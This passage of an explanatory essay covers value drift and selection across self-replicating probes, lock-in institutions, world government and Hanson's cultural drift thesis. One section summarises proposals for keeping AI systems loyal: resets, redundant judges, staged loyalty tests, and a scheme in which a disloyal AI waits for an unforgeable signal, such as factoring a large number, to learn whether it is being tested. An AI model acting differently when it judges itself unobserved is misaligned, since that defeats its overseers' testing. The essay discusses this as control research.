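Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) revisited the question in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, using a model they considered more realistic. The original probes fare worse in this model, where mutants drive them to extinction and then spread through the galaxy in their place.

The original probes have no such protection if mutants can also live without them. A mutant might build copies of itself from asteroids, as its ancestors did, and consume other probes when it meets them. The following pair of equations is only an illustration of this possibility. Both types grow at the same rate on the same raw material, which can support K probes in total, and each original that a mutant consumes becomes one new mutant:

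dx/dt = ax(1 − (x + y)/K) − bxy

dy/dt = ay(1 − (x + y)/K) + bxy

Here the ratio of mutants to originals, y/x, grows at a rate of b(x + y), which is always positive. The originals can't recover, because the mutants don't starve when the originals become rare. Suppose a region is full, with 999 originals and one mutant, and bK is 1 per cent a year. The mutants will be in the majority after about 690 years, and only one original will be left after about 1,400.

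The total number of probes, x + y, stays at 1,000 throughout, so someone who only counted probes would see a thriving exploration programme even when none of the surviving probes still had the founders' instructions. Mutation of this kind therefore shows how a population can flourish while its original version disappears, but it does not explain an empty galaxy.

Equations like these leave out geography, which may protect the original probes at the front. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, describes the original probes as a disc that expands from the home planet at top speed. A mutation starts a second, smaller disc inside it. Predators, like their prey, have to stop to replicate, so they travel no faster and can never overtake their prey in every direction.

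If the first mutant appears at the front, 1,000 light-years from home, its descendants can keep level with the front on that side but will always be 2,000 light-years behind it on the opposite side. By the time the front is 50,000 light-years out, the mutants' disc can cover 96 per cent of the area inside the front. The founders' version would survive as a thin crescent of fast-moving probes, with mutants everywhere behind it. Even the crescent might not survive, since Wiley notes that enough separate mutations around the home planet could surround the originals.

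To prevent all this, a designer might add a "kill" code that stopped any probe once it had mutated too far to recognise the original probes as its own kind. Chen and colleagues advise against tying such a code to self-recognition. Whether founders should take this advice probably depends on what they want. If they mainly want the galaxy explored, a mutant that explores is better than a dead probe. If they want their instructions obeyed, they have a stronger reason to stop mutants, but the code would also select for mutants in which it had stopped working, since those would be the ones that multiplied.

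### How much selection would there be?

Jim Buhler generalises Hanson's argument into what he calls the grabby values selection thesis. Some values encourage expansion more than others, so, other things being equal, we should expect the civilisations or AI systems that control the most territory to hold values that favour expansion. Buhler considers this almost trivially true but is unsure how large the effect would be.

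Buhler distinguishes selection within a civilisation, where the people who care most about expansion gradually gain control of more of its resources, from selection between civilisations, where those with expansive values claim more territory than the rest. He thinks the first process has much more scope, unless a civilisation locks in its values before that process has had time to work. After lock-in, its members would no longer differ in ways that could spread, so only competition with other civilisations would remain. Lock-in resembles Hanson's government that keeps all colonists alike, and it would make the first premise false.

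One commenter on Buhler's essay doubted that there would be much selection of either kind. Strong selection needs many different agents that compete for a long time, with the successful ones gaining influence. The commenter thought that the people competing to control advanced AI so far seem only somewhat more grasping than average, and that a government takeover of their projects might reverse even that. Buhler replied that this assumes early lock-in. If people kept control of an AI system and kept disagreeing about what it should do, those who wanted to expand whatever the consequences might outpace those who insisted on expanding safely. Cautious people who joined the faster group to restrain it might lose their positions or stop arguing for caution.

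Another commenter pointed out that propulsion might matter more than values. If the best engines can bring even a half-hearted civilisation close to the speed of light, an enthusiastic one can't go much faster. A third raised the opposite possibility, that advanced technology might require a step some people would refuse to take on principle, such as running computer processes that suffer. Those people would fall behind unless they could reach the technology another way.

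Shulman's plan to colonise first and act on one's values later is perhaps the most serious objection, since it suggests that people with very different values could all expand at nearly the same speed. Buhler calls this pre-emptive colonisation and accepts that it could weaken selection considerably. But it protects only values that people are willing to wait to act on. It would suit someone who wants good lives in distant galaxies, but not someone who believes that people should leave the stars alone, because colonising them first would mean abandoning that belief.

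A more radical objection is that natural selection will not continue at all. Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that territorial behaviour and the urge to fill every niche come from biological evolution, and that beings who live as software, copy themselves at will and face no scarcity might lose both. But the article also compares an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips with one whose only goal is to make spaceships, and concludes that the spaceship-maker is far more likely to fill the universe with its values. This is still selection, even though it involves no biology, because selection requires only Lewontin's three conditions. Software minds that differed, passed on their differences and expanded at different rates would therefore still be subject to it.

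### Bostrom's case for a single authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argues that evolution might continue to produce complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything that makes their lives worth living. He argues that past progress gives us little reason to rule this out, but he does not claim that it will happen.

His first scenario involves *uploads*, minds that run on computers and are created by scanning human brains. Uploads might find it efficient to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Those who preferred to do these things themselves would lose out to more efficient competitors. The result might eventually be a rich, technologically brilliant society in which nobody was conscious. In the second scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but humour, art and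 friendship have become rare or disappeared because unbroken drudgery is more productive.

Many activities with no apparent practical use, such as dancing or wearing expensive clothes, may have survived so far because they advertise qualities that are hard to see directly. Bostrom doubts that this would keep preserving them. Much showy display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves, and an auditor might be able to verify their abilities more efficiently. Besides, some displays that did survive might be worthless, such as the public destruction of property to win prestige.

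Bostrom calls beings who keep their consciousness and their pastimes *eudaemonic*. Competitors might take their resources and drive them to extinction, or might multiply around them and take everything still unclaimed, without the eudaemonic population ever shrinking. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because those resources might otherwise have supported good lives.

He considers two remedies. The first is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Accurate copying might eliminate random mutations, but new characters can also emerge when minds grow, learn or combine in unforeseen ways, and only a completely static society could rule this out. Accurate copying also would not help if some of the original population were already ruthless. The second remedy is to change what makes a type fit, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising eudaemonic ones.

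Bostrom thinks private charity would not achieve the same result. Powerful competitors might steal from eudaemonic beings or turn the law against them, and some eudaemonic beings would have children who did not share their values. And if a million people want such beings to exist in the distant future, each can see that their own donation would make almost no difference, so none of them donates.

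He also argues that no local government could solve the problem. A state that taxed efficiency to protect art and leisure would become poorer than its rivals, and selection would begin again among states. At the house at the high pass, devotion spread because it brought in more novices, but a protected way of life gives a state no advantage over its competitors. A state that expected to lose might even drop its protections in advance.

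Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could keep control of evolution in the long run. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or a shared moral code that enforces itself. Because it has no outside competitors, it can survive policies that make it less productive. A singleton would make Hanson's second premise false, because settlements would no longer be free to act on their values. It could also make the third false by assigning empty systems before anyone sets out.

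The conclusion follows only if protecting a good life puts settlers at a substantial disadvantage and competition is severe. If Shulman is right that the disadvantage can be postponed, or that it amounts to a trillionth of one's speed, eudaemonic settlers might hold their share without anyone in charge. Bostrom suggests that some could also survive by joining the winning side in a war for resources, under an alliance whose members could prove that they would never betray one another. He argues that this alliance would in effect be a singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous route. He also acknowledges that under a singleton, an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

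It is not obvious how a singleton could enforce its laws across thousands of light-years. Bostrom proposes that every colonist it sends out should have a fundamental desire to obey those laws, and should pass that desire on to any successors. Checking would improve with technology, so that the probability of defection approached zero. This proposal is close to the first remedy, which he had judged inadequate on its own.

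To keep defection unlikely, the probability that any one colonist defects must keep falling as the number of colonists grows. If a population started with one colonist and doubled every generation, and each colonist had a one-in-a-million chance of defecting, we should expect about one defector in the twentieth generation and two in the next. But if the probability started at one in a million and fell by two-thirds with every doubling, the expected number of defectors over all time would be only three millionths. The speed of light prevents any population from doubling indefinitely, so in practice the probability could fall more slowly.

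Bostrom suggests that a singleton could postpone wide settlement until it had the technology to do this. It would then have to stop anyone from leaving early, because a single party that left with a long enough lead could begin the race that the delay was meant to prevent.

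## What founders can do to keep doctrine in place

Founders need to know which mechanism of drift each safeguard blocks and whether it makes another one worse. Accurate copies of the rule won't stop a house from misreading it, and a house that charges for beds can still outcompete one that reads the rule perfectly.

### Keeping the record intact

Copying error is the easiest mechanism to block. Suppose a house keeps five independent copies of the founders' manuscript, and each has a given provision wrong with probability 0.01. Members who follow the majority go wrong only if at least three copies do. The probability of that is

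10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵,

or about one in 100,000. A single copy would mislead them a thousand times as often.

But suppose there is also a 0.005 chance that something corrupts all five copies at once, such as an abbot making the same mistaken correction in each. The majority would then be wrong about once in 200 times, compared with about three times in 200 for a lone copy, so the four extra copies cut the risk only to a third. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.005. If every generation ran both risks, the chance of an abbot corrupting the provision within fifty generations would be 22 per cent, while the chance of independent errors making the majority wrong would be about one in 2,000. A house therefore gains more from keeping its copies at different passes, in the care of different people, than from adding a sixth to the same shelf.

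Digital records have the same strengths and weaknesses. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask whether an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years or more. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Small hardware faults are nearly independent, so repetition makes the resulting errors exponentially rarer. The hardware needed to keep a long calculation's error rate steady grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

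A meteor strike would damage everything in the computer at once, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places. Such accidents are rare and easy to notice, so the institution would have time to replace one copy before losing another. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the record.

An intact record still needs interpretation. Error correction protects stored data from damage, but an agent can also change by correctly processing undamaged data. To pursue a goal it has to keep learning, and if its goals aren't separate from its other habits of thought, as human values seem not to be, what it learns may shift them. The concepts founders used to state the goal can change too. Once the tunnel opens, someone with a perfect copy of the rule still has to decide whether a passenger stuck at the tunnel's railway station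 is a "traveller" crossing the mountains.

### Recording reasons and checking practice

The easiest precaution against hardening is to write the reason beside the rule, along with the circumstances in which the rule lapses. The founders could have written: "The members bar the door at midnight because bandits work the pass. If ten years go by without an attack, leave it open." Later teachers would then have less need to invent reasons, and a house in a safer place could change the practice without anyone suspecting it of disloyalty.

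When founders write down the reasons for a rule, members can use those reasons to argue against it. If the rule is to keep a night watch because of bandits, a member who dislikes getting up at night may claim that the bandits have gone, so the founders should also write down what evidence would show this. Founders who don't know which parts of their method matter can say so, which at least warns successors to change one thing at a time.

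Founders can use inspection to find departures from doctrine that nobody reports. Cistercian abbots and franchise companies both relied on it, and it might have revealed that each unit over Iraq had dropped precautions the others were counting on. But inspectors who check only the letter of a rule tend to make it more rigid, so they should also ask whether the practice still serves the rule's recorded purpose.

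Inspectors learn their standards from the people around them. If all the houses have drifted in the same direction over sixty years, an inspector who grew up in one of them may find nothing wrong with the others. Inspection of this kind keeps the houses similar to one another, but they stay close to what the founders intended only if the inspectors judge them by a standard that hasn't changed.

### Waking the founder

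One such standard would be a founder who slept in the cellar and woke only to settle disputes. Founders who stayed awake would not serve the same purpose, because they might change their minds or lose control of the houses. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

They propose something close to the sleeping founder. They argue that writing preserves too little, since nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. An institution could instead store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

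For each important or unfamiliar question, the institution would start a fresh copy of this judge from the stored state. The copy would have had no experiences since storage that could change its values, and it would learn only what it needed to decide the case. But whoever briefs the judge can influence the verdict. A founder may approve of fees if first told that they paid for forty new beds, but may not if first told about a penniless man left in the snow. The institution would therefore start several copies and brief them differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the answer.

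It would also need to tell drift from learning. Finnveden and colleagues would suspect drift in any of these cases:

- The judge's conclusion plainly contradicts values that the founders stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy hears a faithful summary of the conclusion and is confident that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The conclusion depends on something that ought not to matter, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

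The less-informed copy should be slow to object, because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible.

This is a practical version of the test of informed endorsement, which corrects the founders' beliefs and leaves their goals alone. It works best when the judge needs only a few facts, such as that the tunnel exists. A judge might need years of philosophy before it could decide whether a machine can be a traveller, and by then it might no longer think like the founder the institution had stored.

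Most decisions are too small for this treatment, so the systems making them would aim to do what the judges would recommend. The institution would often reset these systems to a thoroughly tested state. In jobs that require a long memory, such as research, a copy that had spent much less time on the problem would have to approve each new idea or design. That copy might not be able to tell whether every step was wise, but it could stop a catastrophic one.

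Voting would correct for random drift in individual systems. Many systems with slightly different backgrounds would judge a question independently, and the majority would decide. If a question had too many possible answers for a simple vote, a few systems could draw up plans, and the majority would approve only those it believed to be safe.

The institution would also test a system's loyalty by staging situations, especially crises in which a disloyal system could do great harm. If the testers were at least as capable as the system, they would know which clues might reveal the test. A system could still wait for a signal that its testers could recognise but not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting a system under supervision whenever such a signal appears, and examining its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work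 out whether it is being tested.

If an argument kept causing disagreements that judges couldn't resolve, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and avoid the argument afterwards. Simple AI systems could learn to recognise the argument and keep it away from other AI systems. A more fearful institution could stop all philosophy that might change its values, or halt technological progress so that it never faced an unfamiliar case. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would stop philosophy. Halting technology too early could leave an institution unable to escape the Earth before the Sun destroys the planet.

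### Copies that agree too easily

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes resets for emulated human brains. It defines a "superorganism" as a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The group would choose a saved emulation and test its copies with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of their software. Each copy would then work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, "preventing ideological drift". Billions of these copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with identical loyalties.

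The members would have to accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people would, either because they regard a recent copy as a continuation of themselves or because they would die for a cause anyway. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that even perfect copies of a person may not want the same thing. If the original cared about her own happiness, each copy will care about its own, and the copies may come into conflict. They also warn that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, and possibly for AI systems.

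Agreement among the copies may prove very little, because they can all share the same mistake. Suppose a clever but mistaken argument can persuade any mind like the founder's that a compulsory "gift" isn't a payment. A hundred reset copies will then vote unanimously to accept such gifts, and anyone who treats their votes as independent will become more confident in the wrong answer. Varying the briefings exposes only mistakes that depend on the briefing, so it would not catch this one.

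Asking a less-informed copy of the founder could help if the conclusion looked strange from outside, but not if it sounded harmless in summary or if the founder had been open to it all along for a bad reason. Blocking dangerous arguments has a similar weakness. The institution recognizes these arguments by the trouble they cause, such as disagreement among the judges, so it would miss one that fooled every judge.

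An institution can make its judges less likely to share the same mistakes by using different kinds, such as emulations of several founders together with AI systems of different designs. But the more the judges differ, the harder it is to tell whether a dissenter has noticed an error or has different values. For example, if one founder cared about travellers and another about the members' hard life, the result of a vote between their emulations would depend on how many copies of each the institution was running.

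### What the safeguards cost

Resets also erase what a copy has learned. Suppose a copy needs ten days to learn its job and has a one in a thousand chance of drifting each day. If the institution resets it every 20 days, it spends half its time learning and has a 2 per cent chance of drifting before each reset. Resetting it every 100 days leaves 90 per cent of its time for useful work but raises the chance of drift to almost 10 per cent.

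The institution could lose less by saving a new state after the training, as Shulman suggests for tasks that need preparation. Finnveden and colleagues would look for the smallest change that gives a trusted system the skill, then test the result. But each new saved state is another one the institution has to trust, and the specialists' skills may be hard to recombine.

Hanson makes this last point in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman. If copies adapt to different jobs, they may be hard to merge into one mind that has learned everything. The version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than the specialist in it. Finding and removing differences in values might also take a lot of work, because a large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. Hanson observes that successful organisms and organisations have often enforced shared values within a brain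 or a firm, but much less within a species or a nation. He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman expects from shared values.

Shulman expects superorganisms to have an advantage in competition. They could save a worker's state when it is rested, alert and most productive, and start every short task from that state. They could also experiment freely with training and keep only the best results. If Shulman is right, selection would favour communities that reset their members, though it could instead favour those that let their members change if Hanson is right about the loss of innovation.

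We can calculate how much a safeguard can reduce the houses' fitness before it defeats its purpose. Suppose strict houses have a fitness of 1.0 and lose 5 per cent of their successors to a relaxed version with a fitness of 0.92. The strict version survives under the condition for a lasting share, because 95 per cent of 1.0 is more than 0.92. If visits, tests and archives stop the losses completely but their expense lowers the strict houses' fitness to 0.90, the strict version dies out despite perfect copying, because 0.90 is less than 0.92. While competition lasts, founders should adopt a safeguard only if it slows their houses' growth less than the drift it prevents would.

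### Removing the competition

Founders could escape this limit by removing the competition. Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which might in principle stop competitive pressure from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government, like Bostrom's singleton, could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. It might form voluntarily, as national elites handed over power to global bodies, or through conquest by a country whose economy had grown much faster than its rivals'. Such a government would make it possible to choose the future but wouldn't guarantee that anyone did. It would also have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have covered only a small part of the time life on Earth has left.

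Independent parties can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed on and enforced their own rules. They limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for starting places. Each day they moved along one spot, so that everyone eventually had a turn at each.

Similarly, all the houses could agree never to charge for beds. Each would be tempted to break the agreement, and a promise alone gives the others little protection. Assadi mentions a proposal for environmental treaties in which each country deposits money in advance and loses it if it cheats. If a house could make 30 silver coins from secret fees, and visitors would catch it half the time, its deposit would have to be more than 60 coins to deter it.

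Rivals might also build machines together to enforce their agreements, but Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest as a reason for caution. Entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert readers while secretly letting a country claim credit for dismantling fake weapons. The winning program could accept an object with only a tiny amount of fissile material as a warhead.

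Shulman suggests joint inspection teams made up of copied minds from every party. All parties could examine the software that housed the team, and each member could raise the alarm independently. The team could send only short public messages, and regular resets would erase whatever else it had learned, so a country could admit inspectors without giving away its military secrets.

If defence had a strong enough advantage, no agreement would be necessary. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, could keep their way of life as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. A house at an inaccessible pass would be similarly safe from competitors. But defence would not prevent internal changes, such as members misremembering the rule or coming to love the quiet.

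Assadi combines the conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an *evolutionary future*, one that competition determines and almost nobody would have chosen:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts these probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent should give an evolutionary future at least a 21 per cent chance. This lower bound assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems, and that nothing else could stop the competition. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but uses the formula to show how confident one has to be to dismiss the possibility. Even if each probability were only 20 per cent, the bound would be 0.8 per cent.

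Finnveden and colleagues consider what a single institution could do if most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up and it had uncontested military and economic dominance. It could make as many loyal AI systems as it needed, and these would do all the essential work, so a strike by everyone else couldn't bring it down. At the extreme, it could assign one AI system to watch each person. They think it could probably manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped others from acquiring enormously destructive weapons, building a rival of similar strength or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space.

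Like a singleton, such an institution could survive with less competitive values than its rivals, because a small advantage in growth matters little once one side controls nearly everything. It could therefore use slow, wasteful safeguards that would ruin a house with competitors. It could also preserve a design that multiplies slowly, whereas Harris's locked copies preserve whichever design multiplies fastest. The main exception is meeting an alien civilisation, which might be just as powerful. Finnveden and colleagues are unsure whether a very centralised world would be more vulnerable to hacking.

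### Who keeps the enforcers loyal?

An institution with no rivals also has nobody outside it to show that it is getting worse. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson warns that global governance may increase the "rot" of the whole world system. Assadi explains that living things, legal systems, software and firms all seem to deteriorate with age, and that a world government would have no competition to keep it in good order. When a single house decays, travellers can go to another, and a better-run house may eventually take over its pass, but if one order holds every pass, its decay affects them all.

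Testers can also drift, because they may have to study the same information that changed the system they are testing. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a few sound testers would be enough, since they could raise the alarm and have everyone reset. If each of 20 testers independently had an 80 per cent chance of drifting, all 20 would drift only about 1 per cent of the time. This argument is much weaker if the testers don't fail independently because they are copies of one mind and the information changes any mind of that kind, as with the unanimous judges.

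Somebody also has to look after the saved states. A keeper who replaced the founder's stored mind with a slightly different one would change doctrine everywhere at the next reset, and every loyalty test would confirm the change. To guard against this, an institution could store states in several places under different keepers and let all its members compare them, as a house should do with its copies of the rule. That would make tampering harder, but members still wouldn't know what to do if the keepers colluded.

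The institution's goals may also conflict with one another. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one whose goals are to keep power, obey its population and leave that population's beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up at least one of these goals. It could then drift from what its founders intended even if all its records and enforcers were reliable.

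### What is possible, what is likely and what is wise

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in would be feasible. They consider the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would keep sharing the institution's goals, because they know of no argument that rules out every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate the internal sources of drift it wanted to. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since that would be compatible with complete stagnation.

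All this depends on solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version because it could manage with AI of roughly human ability and would not need its systems to outperform unaligned ones.

Whether anyone will create such an institution is a separate question. Finnveden and colleagues argue that even a small constant chance of entering a stable state adds up. If a society had a one in 10,000 chance each year of entering a state it could never leave, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years. This suggests that some features of society will eventually become fixed, but gives founders little reason to expect that those features will be theirs. Finnveden and colleagues also note that an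 institution could secure stability gradually, first for a few decades and then for centuries. They think disagreement between powerful groups would be a bigger obstacle than the expense.

Assadi suspects that even the best achievable deliberate effort to stop competition from shaping the future would reduce the risk only slightly. The people most worried about competitive pressure tend to believe that leaders' decisions have little effect on history, and if they are right, their own decisions probably have little effect too.

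The attempt could also do harm, because a world government might become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anybody. The Cato Institute objects that people who suffered under a world government's policies could not move elsewhere. Assadi therefore suggests that coordination among independent powers may be a more promising aim.

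Finnveden and colleagues do not recommend lock-in in general, and they count locking in bad values as a possible existential catastrophe. They think a good institution would more plausibly allow a few sources of change that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and resist all others. Such an institution might need many of the same techniques as one that allowed no change. Shulman likewise expects that identical, regularly restored enforcers could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

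## Whether moving away from founder intent is a loss

Before founders adopt safeguards against value drift, they need to decide when a departure from their intent would be a loss. The answer depends on the standard they apply.

### Three standards

Someone who regrets a change in a community may mean that the founders would not have wanted it, that it will keep the community from lasting, or that it is morally wrong. A change can be acceptable in any one of these respects and objectionable in the other two.

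Suppose the founders of an order sheltered only travellers of their own religion. Their successors let everyone in, and merchants of other faiths began to pay for the roof. If reformers then restore the original rule, they do what the founders wanted, but travellers of other faiths freeze outside, and without the merchants' gifts the order soon closes.

Another house makes peace with the bandits by telling them which guests carry silver. The bandits protect the house and share the takings with it, and it founds four daughter houses. It will probably last for centuries, although its founders would be appalled and almost anyone would call the arrangement wicked.

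Suppose the founders kept bonded servants to clear the snow and believed this was the servants' proper place. A later generation frees them, can't afford to pay anyone for the work, and has to close the house. That generation did the right thing, even though it went against the founders' wishes and lost the house.

People who care about founder intent or morality still have reason to want a house to last, since a closed house can't shelter anyone. Hanson, who modelled settlers racing through space, makes this point in *Our Big Oops* (2025), warning that "maladaptive lineages go away". But the case of the freed servants shows that this reason has limits, because it may be better for a house to close if it can survive only by doing wrong.

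### Hanson's "cultural drift"

Hanson thinks the modern world as a whole is failing when judged by whether it lasts. His index, *My Culture Posts*, dates his main essay on the subject, "Beware Cultural Drift", to April 2024 and lists more than fifty posts on culture. He was still adding to them in October 2026.

He uses "drift" more broadly than biologists do. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a 2024 podcast interview, he counts any change as drift, whether or not it has a direction, unless it follows a programme that evolved long ago or selection determines which variants succeed.

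Hanson notes in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most and copy their methods, and a bad net does little harm. Norms about marriage or murder are harder to improve because their results may take generations to appear and neighbours punish anyone who experiments. He concludes that such norms stay adaptive mainly because cultures with better norms outlast or absorb cultures with worse ones.

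The interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift* gives an example. Iran alone allows a trade in organs. Other countries ban it, so people there can't simply try it, and it can spread only if Iran does so well that those countries change their laws.

He also argues there that selection between groups matters more than we might expect. More of today's species descend from ancestors in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, and industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. These are only analogies. Firms keep accounts and can go bankrupt in a year, so we can't infer from their history how strongly selection acted on village marriage customs.

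Hanson's remaining premises say that conditions for this kind of selection have become much worse:

| | The world of 1700 | The world today |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities of about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures, whose elites largely share a single one |
| What happens to a culture that goes wrong | War, famine or disease weakens it, and neighbours take its place | It rarely dies, and differences in fertility are the main pressure left |
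| How fast surroundings change | The world doubles in size in about a thousand years | The world economy doubles in under twenty years |
| How members treat norms | They try to do what their parents did | They celebrate people who campaign for new norms |

The number of separate cultures affects how much damage a bad norm can do. Suppose each house has a 2 per cent chance per generation of adopting a ruinous norm, and daughter houses of sound ones soon replace those that are ruined. About 98 per cent of houses will then be sound at any time. But if one authority sets the norm for every house, with the same 2 per cent chance of error per generation, there is a 64 per cent chance that it will ruin them all within fifty generations.

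Hanson expects some norms to go wrong by drifting at random and others by moving back towards habits that farming cultures had suppressed. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that people are becoming more like foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and fertility. Many people would welcome several of these changes, so calling a change maladaptive doesn't mean it is bad.

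The premise about a single elite culture is open to dispute. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, told Hanson that the United States looks more like two evenly matched cultures. Hanson answered that they are evenly matched in elections, where everyone has one vote, but not in universities, the media, law or government agencies. Even if Rutt is right, two cultures inside one country share its laws, and restoring the conditions of 1700 would take far more than two.

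Selection can act on a culture even if the culture survives, since people can copy more successful neighbours. Hanson accepts that people still copy the world's elites, but thinks the signs of status they use to decide whom to copy have drifted too.

### Birth rates and the Amish forecast

Hanson's main evidence is the long worldwide fall in fertility. He says in the interview that he came to the subject through economists' growth models, in which innovation stops if population keeps falling. When he asked why people were having fewer children, he found about half a dozen cultural trends, all of which lowered fertility. He took this as a sign that something had gone wrong with cultural evolution itself.

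The agreement between the trends is weaker evidence than it looks. Hanson found them by searching for causes of low fertility, so they were bound to agree on that. To show that culture has become maladaptive in general, he would need to sample norms without first knowing their effect on births. He offers other symptoms as plausible, including mental illness, drug addiction, over-regulation and excessive spending on medicine, but does not measure how much they reduce a culture's chances of surviving.

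A reader who commented on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* attributed low fertility mainly to economic causes. The reader's reasons were that women can earn more outside the home, children bring in less income, and fewer children die young. Japan's birth rate fell too, and the reader doubted that Japan was just copying Western values. This is a good reason not to blame norms alone, but the Amish take part in the same economy as their neighbours and have about six children or more. Their rules, such as ending school after the eighth grade, change their economic opportunities. Economic conditions and norms therefore both matter, and a culture could in principle adjust its norms as those conditions change.

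Hanson forecasts that world population and the economy will peak and then shrink, while insular, fertile religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) keep growing. He says these groups have been doubling every twenty years and would come to dominate the world in a few centuries, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire.

The Ohio figures for the Old Order Amish are consistent with his rate. At 2.6 successors per member and 28 years to a generation, their numbers would double about every 20 years. A group of 400,000, roughly the size of the North American Amish, would grow to 13 billion in three centuries. At the New Order's 1.7 successors per member, doubling would take about 36 years, and the same group would reach only 130 million. So the forecast depends on whether these groups keep their present habits for three centuries.

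A commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* expects the insular groups to change before they become dominant, as liberal factions split off and rebuild something like today's majority. Two examples show that a group can change its habits long before it dominates anything. The Hutterites' fertility fell steeply after generations of large families. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* cites an estimate that about a tenth of Americans descend from the *Mayflower* Puritans, and few of them live as Puritans. Hanson also expects the insular groups to change, but only after they become dominant. They would then form a rich and peaceful world culture and begin to drift in turn.

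Even if the Amish kept their habits, they would not entirely replace everyone else, because some of their children leave. Suppose that 14 per cent of Old Order children join the mainstream, where women have 1.5 children each. The mainstream would shrink to about 19 per cent of the population and then hold steady, because former Amish would keep joining it. A culture that has too few children to replace itself can still last by recruiting, as celibate monastic orders have done for centuries.

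*Considerations on Cultural Drift* sympathises with Hanson but finds the link from population to innovation weak. Charles Jones, whose growth model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. The essay quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose model of guided variation helped found the field Hanson draws on. They argue that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry more if the population fell to 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the economists' models hold for populations they have never observed. Machines that do research could also break the link, and Hanson accepts that human-level AI would change the forecast if it became cheap enough in time.

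### Too little selection and too much

Hanson's worry about culture is consistent with his model of space settlement because the two describe different conditions. In the model, selection is so strong that settlers at the frontier have little left for anything but speed. Settlers spread over thousands of light-years would form a great many separate communities that nobody could hold to a common norm. On Earth today, by Hanson's account, one culture dominates and cultures rarely die.

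How long selection acts also matters. Suppose a ruinous norm halves the number of successors a community leaves, while a generous purpose reduces it by only 1 per cent. Each starts in half of the communities in a population, and the other half lack it. After thirty generations, about one community in a billion would still have the ruinous norm, but 43 per cent would still have the generous purpose. After a thousand generations, only about one in 23,000 would have the generous purpose. Selection over centuries could remove dangerous mistakes while leaving mostly intact the virtues that only slightly reduce a community's successors, but selection over a million years would remove both.

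There may be a middle range of selection that is safe from both dangers, but it is unlikely to be stable. A population that broke up into competing communities to escape cultural drift would later need some way to limit the competition. A community under too little selection may keep its values and then disappear, while one under too much will survive but may no longer value anything its founders did.

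### What kind of change is it?

Biologists would object that random drift is weak in large populations, and billions of people share the modern culture. Hanson's broad definition of drift avoids part of this objection because it includes directional change. He answers the point about chance in *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, where he argues that people infer abstract values from particular examples, often from the same few films, songs and historical events. A large population doesn't protect against an error that everyone learns from the same film.

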